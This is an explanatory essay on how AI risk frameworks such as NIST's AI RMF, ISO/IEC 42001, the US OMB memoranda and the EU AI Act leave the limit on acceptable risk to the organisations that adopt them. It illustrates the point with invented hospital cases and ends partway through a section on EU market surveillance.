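# Why AI risk frameworks leave the choice of acceptable risk to those who adopt them

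## What it means to call a risk acceptable

An AI risk framework is a written set of rules or recommendations that an organisation follows to find, measure, reduce and record the harm its AI systems might do. The organisation that applies the framework, whether it builds AI or only uses it, is the adopter. Most frameworks describe in detail how an adopter should study a risk and what records it should keep. Most give no figure for how much risk is too much and leave the adopter to choose.

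AI risk frameworks differ in who writes them and whether organisations must follow them. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary government guidance. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and an outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets it. The EU's AI Act is a law that places duties on companies that put AI systems on the market and on organisations that use them in their work. Several frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have written their own safety policies.

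### Risk, and what remains of it

Suppose a hospital buys software to rank chest X-rays by urgency. The hospital handles 20,000 urgent scans a year, and the software wrongly sends one in every thousand of them to the bottom of the queue, so 20 patients a year wait when they should not. (The figures are invented.) The size of that risk depends on how often the delay happens and what it does to a patient.

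Most definitions of risk combine probability and severity. *Framing Risk* (2023), the part of NIST's framework that sets out its terms, defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, has nearly the same definition: the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Neither gives a formula for combining the two, but engineers often multiply them. A 1-in-100 chance of ten deaths then equals a 1-in-10,000 chance of a thousand deaths, because each amounts to 0.1 expected deaths. Yet many people would accept the risk of the smaller accident and refuse any avoidable chance of the larger one.

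The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also has a much wider definition of risk, for use in any kind of business. Its *Risk management* guidelines (2018), which practitioners know as ISO 31000, define risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. The guidelines deal with risks that organisations face, so a hospital using them would account for a late diagnosis through its effect on the hospital's own objectives. This hardly matters for a hospital, since its objective is to treat patients, but it can matter a good deal for a company whose product may hurt people it has no dealings with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) borrows the overall structure of ISO 31000 but gives the ISO/IEC safety guide priority on content, because that guide deals directly with harm to people.

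Residual risk is the risk that remains after the organisation has applied its safeguards. Suppose a radiologist at the hospital checks the bottom of the queue every two hours and catches nine out of ten misplaced scans in time. Harmful delays fall from twenty a year to two, and those two are the part of the residual risk that the hospital knows about. ISO's official vocabulary of risk terms, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces, includes a note that residual risk can contain risk that nobody has identified. For instance, the software might fail on images from a new scanner that the hospital has not thought to test.

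### Appetite, tolerance and criteria

Once the hospital has estimated that there will be two delays a year, it still has to decide whether to go ahead. Three terms describe the basis for that decision, and people often use them loosely.

Risk appetite is the broadest term. NIST's *Risk Appetite* entry in its online glossary describes it as the types and amount of risk, "on a broad level", that an organisation will accept in pursuit of value. The hospital's board might accept some clinical risk with new software to shorten waiting times, but no risk with patient records. This appetite would guide staff, but it would not determine whether the X-ray software's risk is acceptable.

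The term "risk tolerance" fits the case more closely. In NIST's AI framework it means an organisation's readiness to bear a risk in order to achieve its objectives, wording that NIST adapted from ISO Guide 73, a 2009 vocabulary that is also the source of most definitions in ISO's current one. NIST does not use the term uniformly. Its glossary entries include the degree of risk an organisation finds acceptable, and also the acceptable variance in performance relative to its objectives, which is a different idea. The current ISO definition covers the readiness of an "interested party" as well as that of the organisation, and an interested party is anyone who can affect a decision or be affected by it. Under that definition, the hospital's patients also have a risk tolerance, which may differ from the board's.

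Risk criteria are the terms of reference an organisation uses to judge a risk. They turn a general readiness to take risks into rules that staff can apply. For the X-ray software, they would state what counts as a serious delay, over what period the hospital counts delays, and how many it will accept before withdrawing the software. That number is the limit, the level of risk above which an adopter will not proceed. With the same software, safeguard and measurements, the hospital would go ahead if the board set the limit at three serious delays a year and stop if the board set it at one. The board could not determine which number to choose by studying the X-rays further.

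The first edition of the ISO/IEC safety guide treated evaluating the risk and judging the safety as separate but related considerations. Estimating a risk is part of evaluating it, and setting a limit is part of judging whether it is safe.

### Acceptable and tolerable

In ordinary English, "acceptable" and "tolerable" mean nearly the same thing. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), then the licensing authority for the country's nuclear sites, distinguished between them in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), a document for general readers. Sir Frank Layfield, in his 1986 report on a public inquiry into a proposed reactor, had recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk so that the public and Parliament could express an opinion.

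HSE uses "tolerating" a risk to mean living with it for some benefit, trusting that somebody is controlling it properly, while keeping it under review and reducing it further where possible. Accepting a risk means being prepared to take it "pretty well as it is". HSE's example of a risk that people disregard is death by lightning, which it put at about one in ten million a year. People take a few simple precautions against lightning and otherwise ignore it.

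This gives a regulator two boundaries instead of one. Above the upper boundary, the risk is so great or the outcome so bad that the regulator prohibits the activity. Below the lower one, the risk is so small that no further precaution is necessary. In between, the risk must be brought "as low as reasonably practicable", which British safety engineers shorten to ALARP. Whoever creates the risk must weigh the benefits of the activity and the cost of each further reduction, and may stop only when another reduction would cost grossly more than it gains. A hospital that tolerates two serious delays a year keeps looking for affordable ways to get down to one, which it would no longer do if it accepted them in HSE's sense.

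Other bodies do not keep the distinction between tolerable and acceptable risk. A note in the ISO/IEC safety guide treats the two terms as synonyms. ISO's vocabulary uses the phrase "acceptable or tolerable" in its definition of risk evaluation but defines neither word. NIST uses "risk tolerance" and "acceptable levels of risk" in the same passage without separating them. So in an AI framework, "acceptable risk" usually means only that the risk is on the permitted side of the limit, which covers both of HSE's lower regions. Merging the terms removes the duty to keep reducing a risk that is already permissible, unless the framework restores that duty in another way. The safety guide partly does this by calling for a review of the tolerable level whenever new technology or knowledge makes an improvement affordable.

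The documents also differ on whose view makes a risk acceptable. Under ISO 31000, an organisation's criteria should reflect its own values, objectives and resources, though it should also take account of its obligations and the views of stakeholders. The safety guide bases tolerable risk on "the current values of society". HSE wrote that final judgements belong to the people who have to bear the risk, and that experts should give them the best technical advice they can. An adopter could therefore meet ISO 31000's description of acceptable risk while accepting a risk the public would object to.

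### Five things a framework can fix

A framework can be long and demanding and still permit dangerous systems. Whether it permits them depends on which of five matters it settles: which harms count, what process the adopter follows, how the adopter measures risk, where the limit lies, and who checks the judgement.

Whether something counts as a harm can depend on the definition used. NIST includes threats to civil liberties and rights, and it recognizes harm to parties ranging from individuals and communities to society and the planet. The ISO/IEC safety guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. A lending system that unfairly refuses credit to one ethnic group clearly does harm in NIST's terms, but it is hard to find harm under the safety guide's definition unless the refusal leads to some injury or damage.

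ISO 31000 has the most widely copied process. The organisation sets the scope and the criteria, identifies risks, analyses how likely and how serious they are, and compares the results with the criteria. It then treats risks where necessary, which can mean reducing them, insuring against them or dropping the activity, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the organisation repeats the process. Throughout, it consults, monitors and keeps records. The organisation sets its limit on acceptable risk when it writes the criteria at the start, and applies that limit near the end. If it exceeds the limit, it may add safeguards, but the guidelines also leave it room to reconsider its objectives or revise the criteria, which ISO describes as dynamic and open to amendment.

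A framework can prescribe how to measure risk by specifying a test, a unit and a level of confidence. This is difficult for AI, and the obstacles NIST lists include the lack of agreed and verifiable methods and the gap between laboratory results and behaviour in real use. Frontier developers mostly use a substitute for directly estimating how likely and how severe a harm would be. Ziosi and colleagues describe how these companies define capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger safeguards. A capability threshold can indicate that a model could help someone do damage, but not how probable the damage is, because that also depends on who would attempt it and what else could stop them.

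The limit is the number or description that determines whether to go ahead or stop. Some industries share a public limit. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

The adopter may check its own judgement of acceptable risk, hire an auditor to check it, or answer to a regulator. What the checker is asked to assess matters as much as who the checker is. An auditor who confirms that the hospital stayed below three serious delays a year has checked it against its own limit, but may have no mandate to ask whether that limit was defensible. HSE had such a mandate for nuclear sites, where it could refuse a licence based on its own view of a plant's safety.

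A framework can be strict on four of these matters and still leave the limit open. Suppose one requires the hospital to count both delayed diagnoses and unequal error rates between groups of patients. The hospital must also review the software before launch and every three months afterwards, test it on 5,000 past scans by a prescribed method, and submit the whole file to an independent auditor. A hospital can meet all these requirements whether its limit is one serious delay in 10,000 scans or one in 100. With 20,000 urgent scans a year, the first limit allows two serious delays and the second allows 200.

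### Process standards and outcome standards

In a restaurant kitchen, a hygiene plan is a process standard. It requires staff to wash their hands between tasks, keep raw meat on separate boards and write down the fridge temperature twice a day. A maximum bacteria count is an outcome standard, because it limits the number of bacteria per gram in any dish but leaves the cooks to decide how to meet that limit.

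Standards for steps and standards for outcomes can both fail. A careful kitchen may follow every required step and still serve bad chicken because a supplier delivered a contaminated batch. A careless kitchen may pass a bacteria count because it was lucky on the day the inspector took a sample. A standard can also include a number without being an outcome standard. For example, a rule to keep the fridge below five degrees still prescribes a step.

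The hygiene plan could also require the kitchen to decide what bacteria count it considers acceptable, write the figure down, test its food and act whenever a test exceeds the figure. The plan would then refer to a result, and an inspector could find the kitchen in breach of it. It would still be a process standard, because a kitchen that set a dangerously high figure and stayed below it would comply. ISO 31000 has the same form. It recommends that the organisation specify "the amount and type of risk that it may or may not take", but leaves the organisation to decide what that amount and type should be.

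In its safety guide, ISO/IEC calls it critical for a committee drafting a standard to determine who will assess the risk. The committee can assess the risk itself, which suits a particular product with known hazards, or leave the work to the manufacturers and suppliers who will apply the standard to hazards they identify themselves. A committee that has assessed a particular product's risk can write the result into the standard, which is harder to do when the assessment is left to manufacturers and suppliers.

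When an AI framework lets its adopters set the limit on acceptable risk, its drafters have chosen one of several options. This choice raises the questions of whether they had a principled reason for it or avoided a decision that somebody should make on the public's behalf, and what happens when each adopter sets its own limit.

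## NIST and ISO/IEC 42001: the organisation sets its own limit

NIST explicitly leaves the limit to the adopter. The three-paragraph passage on risk tolerance in its AI framework opens by stating that the framework can help an organisation prioritise risks but "does not prescribe risk tolerance". ISO/IEC 42001 also leaves the limit to the organisation, which must write risk criteria but decides what they contain.

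### The passage on tolerance

NIST gives several reasons why risk tolerances differ. Laws can influence them, and so can policies and norms from system owners, industries, communities and policy makers. NIST also says that the level of risk that is acceptable "to organizations or society" depends heavily on the context and the use, and will probably change as AI systems and norms do. It makes sense to tolerate more errors from a spelling checker than from a program that controls a ventilator, because the errors do less damage. NIST adds that tolerances may vary between organisations because of their "particular organizational priorities and resource considerations". A difference in resources is harder to defend, since two organisations could use the same system on similar people, and one could accept more harm because it has less money to prevent it. NIST notes that resources affect tolerance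 but does not say whether they should.

In the second paragraph, NIST says that businesses, governments, academics and civil society are still debating how to weigh harms against costs and benefits. It concedes that until the difficulties of specifying a tolerance are resolved, there may be contexts where a risk management framework is "not yet readily applicable". That would be a serious limitation, because if nobody can say how much risk is tolerable in some use of AI, an adopter cannot make up for that by following the framework carefully. But NIST does not name any such context or tell adopters what to do if they are in one.

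Under the third paragraph, organisations should start with existing regulations and guidelines on risk criteria, tolerance and response. Where no established guidelines exist, they should define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves. Once they have defined it, they can use the framework to manage their risks.

For a national bank, the existing guidelines now include a framework from its federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026). Examiners use it to evaluate how banks use AI, or "Super Intelligence", the US government's current term for it. The framework covers human controls, testing and internal audit, and includes an illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers. Rules like these can greatly affect a bank's practice without setting its limit on acceptable risk. NIST's examples of what a sector may already have are definitions of harm and requirements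 for documentation, reporting and disclosure. An organisation could comply with all of these and still have to choose a risk tolerance.

The order of precedence is also looser than it first appears. NIST's list of sources of existing requirements includes "organizational" ones, so an adopter's own earlier policy counts alongside the rules of its sector or profession. The passage also does not define "reasonable". In negligence law the word is demanding because a court eventually applies it to what somebody did. Nobody is responsible for applying it here, because the framework is voluntary and NIST does not inspect the organisations that use it.

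### Where the framework uses the tolerance

Much of the later work depends on how much risk the adopter chooses to accept. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of the framework that lists what an organisation should achieve, has four functions, each divided into numbered subcategories. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the system and its context, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers what the organisation does about the results.

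Under Map 1.5, the organisation determines and documents its risk tolerances. NIST expects governing authorities to set the policies that direct risk tolerance, and Govern 2.3 makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about AI risk. Under Map 3.2, staff examine the financial and other losses that errors could cause and relate them to the tolerance. Under Measure 2.6, which covers safety, the organisation demonstrates that the residual risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance". No other subcategory includes this comparison. For privacy, security, and fairness and bias, the organisation only evaluates and documents what it finds.

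Under Manage 1.1, the organisation determines whether development or deployment should proceed. That entry does not mention risk tolerance, and under Manage 1.3 the possible responses to a high-priority risk include accepting it. An organisation could therefore find that a system exceeds its tolerance and go ahead anyway, with a documented reason.

The organisation's risk tolerance also affects how thoroughly it looks for risks. Govern 1.3 bases the amount of risk management on that tolerance, and Measure 1.3 calls for consulting outside experts, users and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". An organisation with a high tolerance can therefore justify testing less and consulting fewer outsiders, even though they are the people most likely to say its tolerance is too high.

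Even writing the tolerance down is optional. NIST says that organisations may select from the categories and subcategories according to their needs and resources, so a company could skip Map 1.5 and still say that it uses the framework. A company that does complete Map 1.5 can satisfy it with any figure. NIST calls the entries in the Core "outcomes", but the outcome in this case is that a document exists, which makes Map 1.5 a process standard.

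### When development should stop

One sentence in the framework does look like a limit of NIST's own. NIST writes that where a system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels", the organisation should safely stop developing and deploying it until the risks can be "sufficiently managed". Its examples are imminent significant negative impacts, severe harms that are already occurring, and catastrophic risks. This is strong for voluntary guidance, because it applies to development as well as release and has no exemption for systems with large benefits or for companies whose competitors would carry on.

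NIST does not say who decides that a risk has become unacceptable. The sentence before the one on unacceptable risk concerns risks that "the organization determines to be highest", and the organisation also decides whether to proceed under Manage 1.1. The framework names no outside body that the organisation must notify or that could overrule its decision. In practice, an organisation has to declare its own system unacceptable before the sentence on unacceptable risk has any effect.

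How much discretion this leaves depends on the example. If hospital software has already contributed to several deaths, people outside the hospital may find out, and it would be hard to argue that the harm was not severe. Whether a catastrophic risk is "present" is far more open to argument. If any chance of catastrophe counts, the sentence would require a good deal of work on the most capable models to stop, including at companies that have safety policies because they take such risks seriously. If only a substantial chance counts, the adopter has to decide what is substantial, because the example describes the severity of the outcome but not its probability.

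The condition for starting again is also loose. NIST's options for responding to a risk include accepting it, so an organisation could claim to have "managed" a catastrophic risk by formally accepting it. NIST presumably did not intend that reading, but the wording allows it.

### How NIST came to leave the limit open

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The section, now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, gave NIST two years to work with public and private organisations on a "voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". The framework had to include common definitions, case studies, and methods for developing trustworthy systems, assessing them and mitigating their risks. Congress barred NIST from requiring specific technology products or services but did not mention risk tolerance.

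The statute did not settle the matter, because a voluntary framework can still recommend a limit, just as a health agency can recommend a maximum amount of alcohol without punishing anyone who drinks more. But the statute made a recommended limit less likely. It called for definitions of trustworthiness common to all sectors, and a single limit could hardly suit both a bank's chatbot and a hospital's alarm. It also directed NIST to align with international standards where appropriate, and ISO 31000 already left risk criteria to the organisation.

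NIST committed itself to a "voluntary, and non-prescriptive" framework in its *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (December 2021), which followed a public request for information and a three-day workshop. The paper promises a catalogue of outcomes and approaches in place of "one-size-fits-all requirements". It also calls for a framework that is "law- and regulation-agnostic", so that organisations could use it under any legal regime. The paper does not discuss tolerance separately, but a numerical limit would have been out of place in a document of this kind. It urges attention to the "aggregate risks" from unlikely but very damaging effects of AI systems, but proposes no way to set a limit on that aggregate. An organisation that sets a tolerance for its own systems does not limit the total.

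Two drafts followed in 2022. In the August draft, the sentence about stopping applied to systems that presented "the highest risk". The American Civil Liberties Union objected that it was unclear how anybody would decide which risks were highest or lowest. Its *Call for Comments AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) gives examples of how such labels can mislead. A tool can seem low-risk while few people use it and become high-risk as its market share grows. A tool that predicts who will need abortion care carries different risks depending on whether abortion is legal where the person lives.

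The ACLU also objected to treating "society" as though it had a single risk tolerance, since the people with power over a tool are often not the people it puts at risk. It thought it unrealistic to expect companies to voluntarily forgo profit from a tool they had already paid for, unless a regulator or a binding agreement held them to the framework. Several of its proposals would have let adopters keep setting the limit but made that limit more visible. For example, it wanted organisations to publish in advance the conditions under which they would abandon a project, and to consider declaring lines they would not cross even if the law allowed it. It also wanted affected communities to take part in decisions, and called the draft's provision for consulting them "simply insufficient".

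The final text of January 2023 replaces the draft's "highest" with "unacceptable" and counts only "significant" impacts. The draft required an organisation to stop until it had sufficiently "mitigated" the risks, and the final text changes this to the weaker "managed". It is unclear whether the ACLU's comment influenced these edits. The ACLU had asked who decides, and the final text leaves that decision to the organisation. It keeps the reference to what is acceptable to "society" and has no provision for adopters to publish their conditions for stopping.

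### The federal government as an adopter

A government that adopts NIST's framework has to choose a risk tolerance, as every other adopter does. The National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the White House, had recommended a pilot in which at least three federal agencies would use the framework. In September 2023, four of its members pointed out that the government would then need to define its tolerance just as a private company would, and decide what level of risk is unacceptable (Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2023, *Implementing the NIST AI RMF With a Rights-Respecting Approach*). They added that its commitment to civil rights "cannot waver" while it does so. Their statement came from a working group and expressly did not represent the views of the full committee.

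The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for how US federal agencies operate, issued a binding memorandum on their use of AI in March 2024. The Trump administration replaced it with another, M-25-21, in April 2025. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, found more continuity between the two than the change of government would suggest. Friedler contributed to the 2024 memorandum. Both memoranda list minimum risk management practices, and an agency that does not follow them for an AI system must stop using that system until it does.

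The 2024 memorandum applied these practices to AI that affected safety or rights. The current one combines those groups into a single category, which the White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) calls "high-impact AI". OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including emergency services, law enforcement risk assessments and the medically relevant functions of medical devices. Friedler and Selbst note that the newer list omits election infrastructure and many uses in education that were on the older one.

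The minimum practices in the 2025 memorandum include adequate human oversight and remedies or appeals for people affected by AI-enabled decisions, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. Agencies must also publish their risk determinations and any waivers, with a justification. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* explains that an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or impede critical operations. Health agencies had until April 2026 to put the practices in place.

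The memoranda go further than NIST does. The government now has a common list of uses that need special care, and an agency that skips the required steps has to stop. But the memoranda do not set a level of harm at which it must stop. A benefits agency could test its fraud detector, train its staff, offer appeals and find that the software wrongly flags 2% of honest claimants. It would still have to decide whether 2% is too many. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* page describes the 2025 memorandum as a "more flexible, agency-driven model" than its predecessor. The working group had written of the federal government defining "its risk tolerance level", which suggests a single level, but each agency now accepts risk for its own systems.

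According to its website, NIST is revising the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), though the site still presents the 2023 text. A notice on the framework says that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. These instructions concern which harms an adopter should consider and do not change the passage on risk tolerance.

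NIST's supplements to the framework each cover a narrower subject, but its 2024 profile for generative AI still contains no specific limits. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, notes that organisations are to apply that profile according to their own requirements, tolerance and resources. Wang approves of this, and is promoting a method of governance that gives the deploying organisation the final say. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, which will direct operators towards "specific risk management practices to consider". That wording suggests more detail about process, though the profile could still include limits.

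Draft guidance from October 2026 is written even more from the adopter's point of view. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces a document on managing technology risks, including AI risks, alongside an organisation's other risks. The document would help executives compare these risks in "financial, mission, and reputational terms". An executive who judges AI risk in these terms will notice harm to outsiders mainly when it also harms the organisation.

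### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management system standard, like ISO 9001 for quality, so its requirements concern how an organisation manages its policies, responsibilities and reviews. An organisation that wants a certificate has to meet every requirement in the main clauses, whereas adopters of NIST's framework can choose which subcategories to use.

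Clause 6.1.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to establish and maintain AI risk criteria that distinguish acceptable risks from unacceptable ones and support risk assessment and treatment. This is firmer than anything in NIST's framework, because an organisation with no criteria cannot conform. The clause does not specify what the criteria should be. A note refers readers to two guidance documents for help with deciding how much risk to take, one of which is ISO/IEC 23894 (2023), on AI risk management.

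ISO/IEC 23894 follows the structure of ISO 31000 and adds advice specific to AI. When an organisation defines its risk criteria, it should try to understand the uncertainty in every part of the system, including the data, the model and the people who work with it. It should also consider its own knowledge of AI and its ability to deal with risks that materialise. An inexperienced organisation that followed this advice would set a stricter limit than an expert one. But the document is guidance, so an organisation cannot be out of compliance with it.

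Clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires a risk assessment process that fits the organisation's AI policy and objectives and gives consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated. Staff analyse what a risk could do to the organisation, individuals and societies, estimate how likely it is where they can, and compare the result with the organisation's risk criteria.

The next step is risk treatment (clause 6.1.3). The organisation selects its controls and checks them against the 38 listed in an annex to make sure it has not missed a necessary one. It can leave out a listed control if it justifies the omission in a statement of applicability. The organisation's own designated managers must then approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk, whereas NIST does not explicitly say who accepts it.

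Clause 6.1.4, on impact assessment, goes furthest beyond the organisation's own interests. The organisation must assess how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies, taking into account where people will use it and under which laws. It must document the result and consider it in the risk assessment, so a company cannot assess its AI solely by what might happen to the company. However, the clause does not automatically rule out a system, no matter how bad the findings are.

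ISO/IEC 42005 (2025), a guide to carrying out impact assessments, comes a little closer to setting a limit. It recommends that organisations set thresholds for sensitive uses, which call for closer scrutiny, and for restricted uses. An organisation that followed this advice would have some limits in place before it assessed any particular system, but it would have chosen them itself, apart from those the law already imposed.

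### What a certification auditor checks

Independent certification bodies award ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Their auditors first review the organisation's documents and readiness, then interview staff and sample records to see how the management system works in practice. They return at least once a year, and the organisation must renew the certificate every three years. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), sets out what these bodies must do and what their auditors need to know about AI.

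An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a management system within a scope that the organisation defines, not the safety of a particular AI product. Auditors look at whether the organisation has a way of identifying and meeting its legal obligations, but they do not test whether it complies with the law.

If an organisation's risk criteria require only that risks be "appropriate", staff cannot use them to separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, and an auditor can record a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement. The auditor can also record one if two teams applying the criteria to the same facts get incompatible answers, if managers never approved the residual risk, or if the criteria contradict the AI policy. For example, an organisation that promised in its policy to put patients' safety before cost would have to explain a limit it justified purely by cost.

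An auditor would find it hard to reject a clear, consistent and properly approved limit for being too high, because a nonconformity has to refer to a requirement and ISO/IEC 42001 has none about how high the limit can be. The auditor might argue that an extreme limit shows the organisation had not really considered its impact assessment, but that finding would still be about how the organisation set the limit. If the records showed that managers had read the assessment, discussed it and kept the limit, the auditor would have little left to object to.

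### Two hospitals with the same alert

Suppose two hospitals, Ashford and Milton, buy the same software to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a reaction to infection that can quickly become fatal. Each hospital monitors 10,000 patients a year, of whom 500 develop sepsis. Ashford accepts one missed case per 1,000 patients, and Milton accepts one per 100. (The hospitals and all the figures are invented.)

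Ashford can therefore miss ten sepsis cases a year and Milton a hundred, so Ashford's alert has to catch 98% of cases and Milton's only 80%. The hospitals use the same software, but each chooses how sensitive to make it. Ashford's setting produces about ten false alarms a day and Milton's about two. Milton has fewer nurses, and its managers worry that staff would start to ignore an alarm that was usually wrong. Their reasoning has some merit, but Milton could miss ninety more cases a year than Ashford as a result.

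Both hospitals can follow NIST's framework. Milton would first look for medical guidelines or regulations that set a maximum rate of missed cases. If it found none, it would define a reasonable tolerance, document it under Map 1.5 and show under Measure 2.6 that its system stays within that tolerance. If a critic called a tolerance of one in 100 unreasonable, Milton could reply that NIST itself lists resources among the reasons why tolerances differ, and there is nobody to settle the argument.

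The sentence about stopping does not distinguish between the hospitals either. Some patients the alert misses will die, so arguably "severe harms are actually occurring" at both. Yet if Milton's staff missed 150 cases a year before the alert, switching it off would make things worse. NIST says that systems meant to assist or replace people need a human baseline for comparison. Milton's limit looks like an improvement on that baseline but negligent compared with Ashford's, and the framework does not specify which comparison Milton should use.

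Both could also obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because each has a criterion that staff can apply and can show that managers accepted the residual risk. The safer hospital could even do worse in the audit. Suppose Ashford misses 15 cases in a year and Milton misses 95. Ashford has exceeded its limit and could receive a nonconformity if it did nothing about it. Milton is within its limit, so a patient who saw only the two audit results would choose the less safe hospital.

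The impact assessment would put Milton's managers under more pressure. They would have to record what a missed case does to a patient, and they might discover that the misses fall unevenly. With two groups of 5,000 patients each, 100 missed cases could be split 25 to 75. The ACLU describes a similar problem in real hospitals, which judged how much care patients needed by using an algorithm that predicted what they would cost. It underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom hospitals had historically spent less. A finding like this could persuade Milton to change the setting, and could expose it to a discrimination claim if it did not. But if the misses were evenly spread, Milton could consider the assessment, as ISO/IEC 42001 requires, and keep its limit.

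Health law is more likely to stop Milton, although it too may permit Milton's figure. Where the alert counts as a medical device, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can review the maker's evidence for its intended use. Milton would be departing from the approved instructions if they specify Ashford's setting, but the decision stays with Milton if they let each hospital choose. The FDA also has less power over hospitals than over manufacturers. According to the ACLU, when the agency learned in 2022 that clinicians were using a stroke triage tool to help with diagnosis, it sent health care providers a letter reminding them of the tool's intended use.

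Other health rules mostly concern process. New York has required hospitals since 2013 to have protocols for recognising and treating sepsis early, and Milton could write its alert into such a protocol. If Milton were a federal veterans' hospital, OMB would presume that the alert's medical functions were high-impact and would require the minimum practices, but these don't set a maximum number of missed cases either. A negligence suit could test the limit, because a court could ask whether a competent hospital would have chosen Milton's setting, and Ashford's choice might be evidence that a competent hospital would not. But a suit could be brought only after someone had been harmed, and the family would have to show that Ashford's setting would have caught the sepsis in time.

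## The EU AI Act: risk must be acceptable, but the provider judges first

The EU's AI Act is binding law, so the legislature could have set limits on risk that NIST and ISO/IEC had no power to impose. It did so for a few uses of AI by banning them. For uses classed as high-risk, the Act requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", and the provider, which places the system on the market, makes that judgement first. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models also judge their models' risks first, under a voluntary code that sets out how.

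### What the legislature decided itself

The bans cover practices that the legislature would not allow however carefully they were done. Nobody may use AI to score people on their social behaviour and then treat them unfairly because of the score, or to build face recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet. Police may use live face recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. A recent amendment also bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without consent, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

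A good safety record is no defence against these bans. A social scoring system that made one mistake in a million would still be illegal. But some of the bans leave room for judgement. The ban on manipulative AI applies only where the manipulation causes or is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm", and the Act sets no numerical threshold for "significant".

The high-risk list includes AI for recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring, border control and policing, as well as AI that is a safety component in products such as machinery. Listing a use was also a decision about acceptability. The legislature decided that a company may sell software that ranks job applicants if the company takes certain precautions, but it did not decide how many qualified applicants the software may wrongly reject. For some listed uses, a provider can avoid the high-risk rules by concluding that its own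 system poses no significant risk of harm and documenting that conclusion, unless the system profiles individuals.

HSE sorted nuclear risks by size, whereas the AI Act sorts systems mainly by use. Two recruitment tools are therefore in the same class even if one makes ten times as many mistakes as the other. Any distinction between them must come from the rules for that class, which include the rule on acceptable risk in Article 9.

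### Who judges, and by what test

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives the wording in force since July 2026. A provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. Under ISO 31000, a company need only consider the effect on its own objectives, but the Act specifies which harms count, so the company must also consider the harm to a wrongly rejected job applicant.

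Article 9(5) requires the provider's measures to leave a residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall. The passive wording leaves out who judges, but another article makes the provider responsible for complying, so in practice the provider judges the risk before it sells the system. It must consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups, but Article 9 does not require it to consult them or anyone else.

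Some deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems in their work, will have to assess the risk again. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes a draft template for the fundamental rights assessments that these deployers must complete before they start using such a system. They will have to send the results to the national authority. The assessments could reveal a problem that the provider missed, but the Act sets no level of harm at which the deployer must give up the system.

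Article 9 does not define "acceptable" or set a numerical threshold for it, but it does rank the measures a provider should take. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. This ranking determines how much the provider must do to reduce risk, but not whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because a provider could do everything feasible and still have a dangerous product.

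Paragraph 8 comes closest to requiring a numerical limit. The provider must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". NIST's framework has no equivalent rule. A recruitment software company, for example, would have to set a limit before testing, such as wrongly rejecting at most 3% of qualified applicants. But the company chooses that limit, which only has to be "appropriate" to the system's intended purpose.

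Under paragraph 3, Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so the provider does not have to judge whether other risks are acceptable. Suppose most large employers in a city buy the same recruitment software, and it rejects the same people everywhere. The provider may be unable to do much about this by changing the design of its own product. If so, it can leave that risk out, even if the people rejected would consider it the most serious one.

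### Who can overrule the provider

For most uses on the high-risk list, the provider certifies its own compliance, so no outsider has to agree with its judgement before the system goes on sale. After that, a national market surveillance authority can demand the provider's documents, evaluate the system and order the provider to correct or withdraw it. Under Article 82, the authority must require the provider to remove a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even if the system complies with the Act.

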